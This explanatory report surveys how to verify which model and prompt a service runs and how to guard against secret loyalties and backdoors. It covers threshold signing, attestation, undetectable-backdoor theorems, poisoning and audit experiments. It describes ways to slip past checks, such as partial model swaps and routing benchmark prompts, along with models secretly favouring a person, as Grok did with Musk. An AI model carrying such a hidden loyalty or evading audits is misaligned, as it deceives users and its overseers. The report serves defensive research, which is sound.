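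The server does almost no extra work. A laptop without a separate graphics card received 7 to 15 checked tokens a second from Llama 4 Maverick, a model it could not have run itself, and a desktop with a consumer GPU received 24 to 33. The tests used a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. A slower home connection could reduce those speeds, because the server has to send intermediate results as well as the answer. The method is no use for a closed model, because the customer needs data computed from the weights.

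### Fingerprints of a model's activations

Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers. They depend on both the weights and the input, so they can serve as a fingerprint of the model that handled a request. An ordinary hash of them would be too strict, because two GPUs running the same model on the same input can round differently.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a locality-sensitive hash, which lets the checker recognise activations that are close but not identical. The provider sends this short fingerprint of the activations with the answer. A checker with a copy of the model runs it over the prompt and answer, computes its own fingerprint, and accepts the answer if the two are close enough. Checking is faster than writing the answer because the checker can process the finished text in one pass.

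TOPLOC can detect a different model, an altered prompt or a change in numerical precision. Its evidence is weaker than a proof because it accepts differences within a tolerance, so it might miss a very small edit to the weights. The checker also needs the weights and a machine able to run them, so for a closed model, only the developer and any auditor it trusts with a copy can use the method. A company's security team could still use it to check whether the servers were running the approved version.

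### Statistical tests on answers

Customers can run one kind of test without the provider's help. They send the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measure whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy. In simplified form, it is

D² = (average similarity within the service's answers) + (average similarity within the copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

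If both sets came from the same model, D² should be close to zero. *From Models to Services* cites a version of this test, called model equality testing, that needed only about ten answers per prompt. In the median case it detected a distortion 77.4% of the time, which is good for so few answers but means it missed the distortion nearly a quarter of the time.

A provider can make a substitution harder to detect. A quantized copy may write almost the same answers as the original, so a test that compares text may not detect it. A provider could also send only some requests to the substitute, or recognise questions from a standard benchmark and send those to the real model. The probabilities that a model assigns to each token carry more information than the text alone, but many services don't reveal them.

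Partial substitution is hard to detect because it reduces D. If a fraction *q* of the answers come from another model, D shrinks to *q* times its full value, and the number of answers needed to detect the substitution grows roughly as 1/*q*². A customer would need about 100 times as many answers to detect a swap affecting 10% of requests as to detect one affecting all of them.

Customers of a closed model have no trusted copy, so they can compare the service's answers only with its earlier ones. This may show that something has changed, but not whether the change was an approved update. Statistical tests are also unlikely to find a backdoor unless one of the test prompts contains the trigger.

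### How these compare with hardware attestation

Hardware attestation can also show that a server loaded a particular model, provided that the signed report includes a hash of the weights.

| Method | Extra cost | What the checker must trust | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of prefill | The mathematics and the verifier program | The committed weights produced the checked tokens |
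| Checked multiplication (Merbaum and colleagues) | Almost none for the server; some work and a fast connection for the customer | That the public weights are the right ones | The public weights produced the answer |
| Activation fingerprint (TOPLOC) | One more pass through the model for each answer checked | The reference copy, the tolerance and whoever runs the check | A model very close to the reference processed the text |
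| Statistical test | Many repeated questions | The reference copy, and that the provider treats test questions like any others | The answers resemble the reference model's on average |
| Hardware attestation | About 3% to 14% in Asad and Grunseid's serving tests | The chip, its maker, its physical security and the reference values | The server loaded the approved software, and the approved weights if measured |

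Attestation is by far the cheapest way to cover all of a closed model's traffic, and companies are already adopting it. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, which builds on attested hardware. Miller also describes a recent case in which a researcher tested whether AI providers were leaking data by putting fake secrets in prompts and waiting to see if anyone tried to use them. The routing service OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, one of which apparently offered only attested hardware. The case involved leaked prompts rather than swapped models, but it is a reason not to assume that a provider is safe because it uses such hardware.

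A proof's security doesn't depend on the server, so a stolen chip key, which is enough to forge an attestation report, wouldn't help anyone forge a FlashProve proof. Wang suggests attested hardware as one way to cover live conversation, and proofs for audits, random checks and decisions important enough to wait for.

Random checks would reduce the computation needed for proofs to a reasonable level. If a provider had to prove one in every thousand answers, chosen at random after it had responded, the proofs would add about 7% to 9% to its GPU time. These checks would have a 95% chance of catching a provider that had used the wrong model for 3,000 answers, but only a 0.1% chance of catching an intruder who had altered a single answer.

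## Who is allowed to sign

A proof or a hardware report can show that particular weights produced an answer, but someone still has to approve those weights. A valid signature shows only that someone used a key, not that they had the authority to approve them. Banks face the same problem with company cheques. If a company has told its bank that two directors must sign, the bank will refuse a cheque signed by only one, even if the signature is genuine.

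A signature on a model or a prompt counts as the company's decision only if the company has a written rule on who may approve which changes. The company also has to tie each key to a role, so that a key for approving prompts can't approve weights, and the program that loads the model has to enforce the rule. In an example from Sigstore's *Threat Model*, Bob checks a file that Alice signed. He has to know beforehand, from a signed list or a policy, that Alice is allowed to sign it.

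Signatures are useless if nobody enforces the rule about who may sign. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on the operating system Linux Mint, in which hackers broke into the project's website and sent users to an altered copy. All the packages in the copy were signed. The copy didn't match the checksum on the site, but users installed it without checking, and within hours the hackers controlled about a hundred machines.

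### Two-person review

SLSA's *Source* grades how well an organisation controls changes to its source code. At Level 1, the organisation uses version control. At Level 2, it keeps a reliable history of who changed what, and at Level 3 it enforces its own rules automatically. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the version of the code used for releases. One of the two can be the person who wrote the change.

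If the author edits a change during review, the reviewers must approve the final version. Approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another. The organisation must also show that it has enforced its rules continuously. If an administrator switches a rule off for an afternoon, the record of continuous enforcement restarts from the next protected version, so a checker can see the gap.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so two AI agents can't satisfy Level 4 by approving each other's work. However, an organisation may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates software libraries, if no single person can influence its identity or code. An AI coding agent would probably not meet the intent of this condition, because anyone who writes text that the agent reads may be able to influence what it does.

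Exemptions from review are generally risky. SLSA describes a project that lets people change documentation without a second reviewer, so an attacker can submit a harmful program disguised as a help file without breaking any rules. System prompts are also text files, and a company that exempted them from review as documentation would make the same mistake.

Two reviewers can't read a changed file of weights the way they can read a changed line in a prompt, so they have to approve the training code, data and settings instead. They then rely on build provenance, a signed record of how the approved inputs became the finished file. SLSA aims to support this kind of tracking for ordinary software, so that a review of the source still applies to the program people run. For a large model, such tracking would require a trustworthy record of the training run, which nobody has yet demonstrated at frontier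 scale.

### Layouts that name who does what

In-toto extends approval rules to every step between writing software and installing it. The project's owner signs a file called a layout, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one, how many signatures each needs, and an expiry date. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of the step's input and output files. The user's program checks all the signatures and confirms that nobody altered a file between steps.

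The monitoring company Datadog uses in-toto to verify add-ons to its software. A developer signs the source code with a hardware token, an automated system builds the package, and the customer's program checks that the package contains exactly the code the developer signed. An intruder who takes over the build system therefore can't add code that no developer approved.

The damage from a stolen key depends on its role. If a step needs two signatures, a thief with one key gains nothing. A thief with enough keys for the testing step can fake test results, and one with enough keys for the build step can replace the product. The owner's key is the most dangerous to lose, because a thief could use it to write a new layout and control the whole process. Torres-Arias and colleagues recommend keeping it offline and using it rarely. They treat a rogue employee as equivalent to a stolen key, which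 is sensible because a verifier can't distinguish the two.

The in-toto paper estimates that the three deployments it studied could have addressed 83% to 100% of 30 surveyed attacks on software suppliers between 2010 and 2019. This is a reasonable case for in-toto, but it depends on guesses about which keys each attacker would have obtained. Checking a Datadog package added less than 0.6 seconds to its installation.

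### Any three of five

Suppose a company requires any three of five officers to approve changes to its assistant's system prompt. The officers come from security, safety, legal, product and engineering, and each has a key on a hardware token. To approve version 42, an officer signs

h = H(prompt ‖ 42 ‖ name of service)

The server loads the prompt only if at least three different keys on its list have signed *h* and 42 is higher than the current version number. Including the service's name stops anyone from reusing an approval for a test system on the public one.

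A rogue employee without a key can propose a harmful change, but the server won't load it unless three officers sign. A rogue officer still has to deceive or recruit two colleagues. Deceiving them may not be hard if they are busy, and xAI's reviewers reportedly missed an unapproved change to Grok's prompt in February 2025. An engineer who runs the servers may be able to remove the signature check. Hardware attestation can reveal the removal if the measured software includes the check.

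Three colluding officers can approve any prompt, and their signatures will look the same as those of honest officers. But they can't hide the change from the other two officers if the server accepts only approvals that appear in a shared log. They can't approve new weights or lower the threshold if those decisions need different keys. Three officers can also block every change by refusing to sign.

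The company has to balance the risk of theft against the risk that too few officers are available. The table assumes that an attacker has a 5% chance of obtaining any one key in a year, that each officer is reachable 90% of the time, and that all of these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Refusals needed to block a change | Chance that an attacker gets enough keys | Chance that enough officers are reachable |
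|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 23% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.003% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 59% |

The risks to signing officers are rarely independent, so requiring three of five to sign may be a weaker compromise than it looks. One convincing email could fool several officers, and all five may report to the same chief executive.

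The company could also use a threshold signature, in which the officers hold shares of one key. In the standard way of splitting a key, *s*, the company chooses random numbers *a* and *b* and gives officer number *x* the value

f(x) = s + ax + bx² (mod q)

where "mod *q*" means taking the remainder after dividing by a prime number *q*. Any three values determine the curve and therefore *s*, but two reveal nothing about it. For example, if *s* = 7, *a* = 3, *b* = 2 and *q* = 11, the five shares are 1, 10, 1, 7 and 6. The first three officers can recover the key by calculating 3 × 1 − 3 × 10 + 1 = −26, which equals 7 modulo 11. Real keys use enormous numbers.

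Rebuilding the key on one computer would give a thief a single target again. FROST, a scheme that the Internet Research Task Force published in 2024, avoids this by having each officer's device compute part of the signature from its own share. The parts combine into one ordinary signature, which works with existing software but doesn't show which three officers signed. Separate signatures seem better for approving prompts, because an investigator will want to know who approved a bad prompt.

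### Stolen keys and revocation

A hardware token or a larger device called a hardware security module prevents a thief from copying a key, but not from using it. Torres-Arias and colleagues describe attacks in which an intruder gets such a module to sign a malicious package. They also mention that attackers twice signed backdoored packages for Fedora, another version of Linux. Tokens that need a physical touch for each signature make this harder, though an intruder who controls the screen may be able to show the officer one text and submit another for signing.

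When a company discovers that a signing key has been stolen, it has to make every verifier stop accepting that key. With in-toto, the project's owner publishes a new layout without the key, which invalidates everything signed with it. This includes approvals that the real key holder gave before the theft, so the company may have to approve some good releases again. An attacker could also keep sending users the old layout, which would still work until it expired. A short expiry period reduces this danger but requires the owner to use the most sensitive key more often.

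In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at US government agencies. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage. A 2024 US government review found that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

### What AI developers are advised to do

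Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each new model before it is deployed, and that someone independently verify that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint. They also want a log of who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it is supposed to behave. An investigator could later compare the model's actual behaviour with the intended behaviour recorded in the log.

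They want more than one person to approve each update to the filters that remove poisoned data, as with changes to datasets. They also suggest dividing the work among separate teams, so that no single insider understands the whole filtering system. They concede that this could make the filters worse, and that it gives more power to the few people who do understand the whole system.

A model needs approval at launch and again for each update. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that an attacker would be most likely to succeed by inserting a secret loyalty at the end of training, when no later training could erase it. But developers keep training models after release, so each update gives an attacker another opportunity.

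Shared approval of prompts should take a modest amount of time. If three officers each spent 15 minutes per change on 200 changes a year, the total would be 150 hours. Shared approval of datasets is likely to take much more time, because datasets change far more often and take longer to review.

Leading developers have described some controls of this kind, mainly to prevent theft. In 2024 OpenAI described an internal service that required several people to approve temporary access to storage containing model weights. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it required two people to authorise access to weights and had tightened its procedures for making changes. Neither company said its servers would reject weights or prompts that lacked enough signatures. The security standard Anthropic was applying at the time did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting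 access to systems that handle the weights.

Prosecution is an uncertain deterrent. Banerjee and Aarne note that US computer crime law is largely untested against employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. An officer who knowingly approves a bad prompt might therefore be harder to prosecute than a hacker who steals the officer's key.

### Leaders who can change the rules

SLSA recommends that administrators follow the same rules as everyone else, and that changes to the rules have their own review. These measures would stop a junior administrator from switching off two-person review. They are much weaker against a chief executive, who could order the officers to sign, appoint more compliant ones, lower the signing threshold from three to one, or tell engineers to run a server that doesn't check signatures.

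Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as evidence of what happens when powerful people lack accountability. Each fraud involved several people and lasted for years, which suggests that requiring three signatures is weak protection if all three signers fear losing their jobs.

Researchers who study secret loyalties want developers to apply "zero trust" to everyone with access to training systems, including executives. Under zero trust, the system checks every request, and nobody gets access because of their rank or because they are on the company's network. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that senior executives and technical leads can override security controls, reach training systems directly, and use versions of a model trained only to be helpful.

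The post also suggests that a company might catch them by monitoring what people ask AI research agents. Its argument is that an attacker would probably use an agent for the difficult technical work, and so would have to give it instructions in more or less ordinary language. This works only if the company monitors its executives too, and if the people reading the logs can report a chief executive to someone else.

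*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* accepts that governance and public scrutiny might deal with loyalties a company states openly, but argues that secret loyalties require technical solutions because they are designed to evade oversight. Approval rules backed by signatures combine governance with a technical solution, since they use technical means to increase the number of people needed to make a secret change.

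The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing signing keys that Datadog and Sigstore use, makes it harder for a leader to replace the signers. When a project changes its list of top-level keys, enough holders of the old keys must sign the new list. If the company in the example used TUF and its chief executive dismissed three officers, verifiers would reject a new list with their replacements' keys until three of the original five officers had signed it.

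However, the company would be locked out if it lost three of the keys in a fire. It could keep a recovery key to prevent this, but whoever controlled that key could overrule the officers.

It also matters who runs the verifier. An executive can more easily order changes to a verifier on the company's own servers than to one already on customers' devices. Apple's devices check server software against a public log for this reason, though Apple also writes the devices' updates and could change the verifier through them. SLSA considers a reputable producer that suddenly turns malicious, and concludes that whether to trust a producer is a judgement call "with no straightforward answer".

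### Outside key holders

Giving some keys to people outside the company would make it harder for a chief executive to pressure the signers. Open-source projects have already tried this. Sigstore's *Security model* describes five key holders from different companies and academic institutions, who protect the keys on which the rest of the service depends. By default, three of the five must sign a change. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) explains the plan to create these keys on hardware tokens during a live stream, so that viewers could check the public keys as the project published them.

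Since 2010, ICANN has relied on outside volunteers from around the world to help guard the most important signing key in the internet's naming system. Staff use the key about four times a year, at ceremonies that at least three of the volunteers normally have to attend. In February 2020 a ceremony was delayed because a safe wouldn't open. That April, during the pandemic, volunteers sent staff the keys to their safe-deposit boxes and watched the ceremony online. The system has worked well for more than a decade, but the pandemic arrangement shows how an emergency can weaken outside control.

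For Debian, a version of Linux, independent organisations rebuild packages from source, and a user can require a certain number of them to get exactly the same result. An attacker would then have to compromise that many rebuilders as well as Debian's own build system. The same approach would suit quantized models, but not frontier training runs.

An AI company could have outside key holders sign only the list of officers and the signing threshold, which rarely change, and let the officers sign the prompts. Staff may need to change a prompt within minutes to stop an assistant from producing harmful answers, and this way they wouldn't have to wait for volunteers in several countries. Repository Service for TUF's *Signing Keys* describes a similar division, with several offline keys for the top-level rules and one online key for routine work. A chief executive could still pressure the officers,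 but could not replace them or lower the threshold without the outsiders' agreement.

Having an outsider approve the list of signing officers, instead of the prompts, also reduces the risk of leaks. The outsider needs to know only who the officers are and what they may sign. To approve prompts, the outsider would have to read them and might leak them, since no one can judge a prompt from its hash.

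Company directors could hold some of the keys, since they are supposed to supervise the chief executive. In September 2024, OpenAI said that a committee of its board could delay the release of a model over safety concerns. This power is similar, but it relies on managers to obey, whereas a server could automatically refuse to run a model without the required signatures. Directors may also be less independent than they appear. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors left. No developer is publicly known to have given a director a key that can block a model or a prompt.

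Government officials could act as witnesses too, and they would be harder for a company to dismiss. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the US executive branch has its own reasons to want loyal models. The executive branch buys AI services, controls chip exports and enforces competition law, so companies have strong incentives to please it. The article also warns that the access officials need to check a model could let them influence its behaviour, and therefore proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, possibly within the Government Accountability Office.

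The article is about testing models, but the objection applies even more strongly to signing. An official who could withhold a signature could delay a release until the company changed the model's answers on a political question. The official would have much less power to do this if they held only one of several keys and the others were enough to approve a release.

Public logs are the easiest of these ideas to adopt, because they are already widely used for certificates and software. A company could publish its approval rule and log every change to it, while recording only cryptographic commitments to confidential prompts. The log could not stop a chief executive from reducing the threshold from three signatures to one, but employees, customers and journalists could see the change.

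## What a valid signature cannot show about intent

Suppose a model passes every check. Three officers signed the weights and the system prompt, nobody stole a key, the approvals appear in a public log, and the servers attest that they are running the approved files. The model could still have a hidden allegiance if the officers didn't know how it would behave, if someone had deceived them, or if they wanted the hidden behaviour themselves.

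A signature covers only a file's bytes, so it can't confirm the intent behind them. A model's hash looks equally random whether the model is honest or secretly loyal.

How much a signature check reduces the risk depends on who is most likely to plant a loyalty. Let *u* be the chance that somebody has planted one without approval, and *s* the chance that one has come through the sanctioned channel. If the check catches every unapproved change, the chance that a model which passes has a hidden loyalty is

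s ÷ (1 − u)

If *u* is 4% and *s* is 1%, the check cuts the risk from 5% to about 1%. If *u* is 1% and *s* is 4%, the risk falls only to about 4%. Nobody knows the real figures. A developer worried about foreign intruders might assume something like the first pair, while a government worried about the developer's owner might assume something like the second.

### Three models that would pass

In the simplest case, the approvers make an honest mistake and sign weights trained on poisoned text that the filters missed. Every record is accurate, but the model has a backdoor. Reading the training data more closely might not have helped, because some poisoned data passes inspection even by informed reviewers. If a hospital then fine-tunes the model and signs its own version, a clinic that sees two valid signatures may assume that two organisations looked for backdoors, even though neither did.

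An approved prompt can also contain the trigger for a backdoor in approved weights. If one team signs the weights and another signs the prompt, neither has missed anything visible in its own file, because the model misbehaves only when a server uses the two files together. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note by Tom Davidson, describes a more serious version, in which an insider puts the trigger into a prompt or a code base and copies of the model that see it pass it on to other copies. The company would be more likely to notice the backdoor if it tested the weights with the exact prompt. But a backdoor may also require a certain kind of task, which the tests might not include.

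Finally, the signers may want the hidden behaviour. A chief executive could have a small team train the company's model to favour the company whenever it advises officials on AI policy. The executive, who can often override the controls meant to prevent this, could then get the required officers to sign the result. Under the definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, this is a secret loyalty as long as operators, auditors and users don't know about it. Signing would then protect the loyalty, because if an engineer discovered it and quietly restored an older, clean checkpoint, the servers would reject that checkpoint.

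### Grok's searches for Musk's opinions

A model can favour someone without anyone having planned it, and its signing records would look the same as if someone had. In July 2025, users found Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's views. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model knew who had made it. If that is right, the weights, prompt and search tool were the ones xAI meant to use, and every hash would have matched its approved value. The hashes would also have matched if xAI had deliberately trained Grok to defer to Musk and then lied about it.

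Users noticed that Grok was looking up Musk's opinions because it displayed its searches. A model that had learned those opinions in training would not have needed to look them up, and users would have had to infer the preference from many answers.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites the episode in arguing that researchers should take secret loyalties seriously. The episode is good evidence that a model can reach the public with a bias towards one person that its developer says it never intended, but weak evidence that anyone has deliberately planted a loyalty.

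### Trusting the tools

In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed how an attacker could exploit a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. A tampered compiler could add a hidden entrance to a login program and pass the tampering on to new versions of itself. The source code of both programs could be clean, so a reviewer who read every line would find nothing. Thompson concluded that checking source code, however carefully, can't make untrusted code safe to use.

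A publisher who used such a compiler would sign the resulting program in good faith. AI developers are in a similar position because they use existing models to write code, filter data and generate training examples for new ones. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors through synthetic data. The new model's records would correctly list the old model as the source of that data, but they would not show that the old model was compromised.

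The comparison is imperfect because Thompson's compiler could copy its tampering exactly, while a model influences its successor through training, which may weaken or change the behaviour. Programmers can also partly guard against Thompson's attack by building the same compiler with a second, independent compiler and comparing the results bit for bit. An attacker would then need to have tampered with both.

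AI developers can't make an exact comparison of this kind, because two different models would not produce identical training data. But they can have another company's model review the code and the data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments could similarly buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. This would help as long as the same attacker had not compromised all of them.

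### Backdoors that no practical test can find

An expert who examined the binary of Thompson's compiler, not just its source code, could in principle have found the tampering. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a trainer could hide a backdoor in a model so well that no practical test would reveal it. In one hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. With a backdoor, the company could secretly sell applicants advice on which small details to change to guarantee approval.

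They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. If M is an honest model, M′ a backdoored one and D any such test, then

| Pr[D(M) = yes] − Pr[D(M′) = yes] | ≈ 0

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A much slower test, such as one that takes longer than the age of the universe, might still succeed.

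Their broadest result covers any method of training a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A malicious trainer can always produce a backdoored version that testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers can't distinguish from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Digital signatures depend on the same assumption, so if they are secure, the theorem holds too.

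In their other main result, the backdoor is undetectable even to testers who have everything, including the weights and the training data. This result is much narrower, covering only two simple types of network with one hidden layer, in which some of the weights are random numbers that training never changes. It also needs stronger assumptions. For one type, certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, must be hard to solve. For the other, it must be hard to find a tightly connected group of points hidden in a random graph.

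In this second result, the malicious trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A training record that proves the trainer ran the right program on the right dataset would therefore not rule out this tampering unless someone also checked the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply these numbers, that the trainer prove it chose them properly, or that several servers generate them together. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's scheme, which derives the random seed from the dataset, would also leave the trainer little room to choose them.

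Neither result shows that anyone can hide a secret loyalty in a large language model. The backdoors change a classifier's decision on a chosen input, which is far simpler than advancing somebody's interests across many conversations. Large language models also have many layers, and training changes nearly all of their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. However, they prove that a trainer can rewrite any network so that the standard method of further training has no effect on it. A customer therefore can't count on a little further training to remove a backdoor.

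### Extensions and limits of the theorem

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the theory to networks with many layers. The backdoor lets the trainer find pairs of different inputs that the model treats as almost identical. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs efficiently. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, then even with unlimited computing power, any test for the backdoor has an advantage over guessing of at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. For a million numbers compressed into 100, that limit would be about 1%.

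The networks still have to meet unusual conditions that ordinary language models don't meet. The first layer must stay random throughout training, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe earlier theoretical work that covers some language models. They consider it far from practical, partly because even the honest models in it would have to contain deliberately scrambled programs.

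A trainer can also use the same mathematics to prove that it made the model, by revealing the secret, which nobody else could have found. This proof would identify the maker even if someone had stripped the signature from the file, but it would show nothing about the maker's intentions.

Poisoned data offers less scope for this kind of secrecy. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples (the responses the examples teach). The paper proves that such an attacker can't install a rule for recognising triggers that is impractical for defenders to reconstruct. If the attacker's examples teach a model to recognise the triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises them too. If the attacker's model misses a share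 ε₁ of triggers and reacts to a share ε₀ of harmless inputs, the defender's error rate is at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The defender needs examples already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and a developer that doesn't know it has a backdoor has no such examples. Complete training records would help because they would include the attacker's examples, though unlabelled. The result also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, which signed checkpoints and certified random numbers are meant to prevent. Good records could therefore force an intruder to rely on poisoned data, where the backdoor can't have cryptographic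 protection. They would not restrict an executive who controls the records.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a defender might remove even an undetectable backdoor. They compare this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. Their approach builds on an old method for correcting faulty programs.

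Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, starting again from 0 after 99, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 20 + 30 picks a random number, say 7, and asks for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7. The user then has the program add the two answers, 27 and 23, and gets 50. The chance that all three answers are right is at least 55%. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

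The method works because addition has a structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for tasks where the correct answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions, such as a straight line. They assume nothing about the model, which may be entirely malicious. But nobody has found a comparable structure in tasks like writing legal advice or computer code, so the method can't yet clean a language model.

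Another defence in the 2022 paper is to add random noise to an input several times and average the model's answers. This blocks backdoors that depend on very small changes to the input. But a trainer who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a backdoor that needs larger changes.

### Auditing models with a known loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* gives a more practical idea of what auditors can find. Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights on 60,237 invented conversations. In some, a user with extreme views was considering harmful action that would benefit a particular politician, and the model encouraged it. In others, the user did not hold such views or supported a different politician, and the model refused.

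After training, the models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of getting a model to reveal itself, such as asking it directly or having it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 answers for each combination of method, model and level of knowledge. They also trained three models with 7 billion weights each on data that contained only 3% to 12.5% poisoned conversations. The table shows how often the loyalty appeared.

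| What the auditor knew | Main models | Models trained on diluted poison |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The above, and what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| That secret loyalties exist, and whom this one serves | 0% to 17%, depending on the method and model | 0% to 3% |

Knowing which politician the loyalty served helped more than knowing the condition that activated it. The best result was five answers out of 30 (17%), while the untouched models gave none. An auditor who suspected the right politician would therefore have had something to investigate. Petri, an automated auditor, held 20 conversations with each model at each level, but couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from the untouched ones unless it knew both the politician and the condition.

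Auditors could work through a list of likely principals and conditions, but with 50 principals, 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, they would need 100,000 conversations. They could reduce that number by starting with the people most able to plant a loyalty, such as the company's own executives.

These results don't show that audits fail in general. Zero out of 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. Lamerton and Roger did not examine the models' internal activity, and they point to earlier work in which simple tests of that activity detected backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne also argue that auditors who can examine the weights often catch backdoors that questioning misses. However, an attacker with better data might build a loyalty that is harder to find than these.

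Checking the training data was more successful. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read 100 random conversations from each diluted dataset and rated how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations given the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at about 3% it was one of three. The samples would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations on average, so the model probably gave many of them a lower rating, but a single correct warning can be enough to start an investigation.

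This test was fairly easy because the poisoned conversations openly encouraged harm and made up a far larger share of the data than an attacker would need in a frontier dataset.

### Transparent records and trustworthy models

Allen and colleagues list five common misconceptions about AI and blockchains, which are public records that many computers maintain together. One is that recording a model's training data and answers on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. Their objections apply equally to other public logs.

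Some researchers argue that a record of the training data does not prove that the developer used it. Even an accurate record would not fully explain how the model behaves, because the training procedure and the computers also affect its behavior. Most training involves some randomness, so they consider it infeasible, even in principle, to check the weights against the recorded process. Someone who has the weights still has no generally effective way to detect a backdoor. Similarly, a record that model X received question Y and gave answer Z does not prove that X ran, and even proof that X ran would not show that X deserves trust.

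Better records can answer some of these objections. Attested training can link the data to the weights, and a record can include the training program and its settings. The claim about randomness goes too far, because Liu and Sharma's system repeats training steps exactly on models with up to 2 billion weights. Nobody has done this for a frontier model, but that is an engineering problem.

The objection about backdoors is much harder to answer, because even if a perfect record let an auditor reproduce the model exactly, backdoor included, the auditor would still have to find the backdoor. Allen and colleagues show that transparency is not enough for trust, but they accept that it can be useful, since published hashes help users of open-weight models confirm that they have the authentic version.

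### How records make audits more effective

Davidson's note explains why defenders should want good records even though records can't reveal intent. It sets out three plans that differ in how well a company protects its models and data.

| | Prevents swapped weights and prompts | Audits the trained model | Keeps tamper-proof records of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
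| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No |

Under Plan C, an attacker can let the auditors examine a clean model and then replace it with a disloyal one. Better audits don't help, because the auditors never see the model that customers use. Davidson suspects that leading AI companies are vulnerable to this swap now.

An audit is worth doing if the company can prevent anyone from swapping the audited model for another, because an attacker then has to hide a secret loyalty in the model that the auditors will examine. Signatures, repeated hash checks and hardware attestation all help prevent swaps.

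Plan A also stops an attacker from adding data that nobody has recorded. The company can filter the data before training, and auditors can search it afterwards for anything that might explain suspicious behaviour. In the blind audits on which Lamerton and Roger modelled their own, three teams with access to a model's weights and training data all identified its hidden objective by finding the small part of the data that revealed it. This gives some support to searching the data, though the teams knew there was something to find. Banerjee and Aarne consider it an open problem whether defenders who suspect a particular behaviour can reliably find the training examples responsible.

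Davidson expects Plan B to be insufficient in the long run. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, companies may not have time to build the systems that Plan A requires. The note therefore suggests devoting about 55% of additional research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. Davidson also guesses that companies will probably have adopted Plan A by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, because AI will have made the engineering easier. This seems optimistic, because companies would still have to want the recording systems, and executives who planned to plant a loyalty would have a reason to oppose them even if AI made them easier to build.

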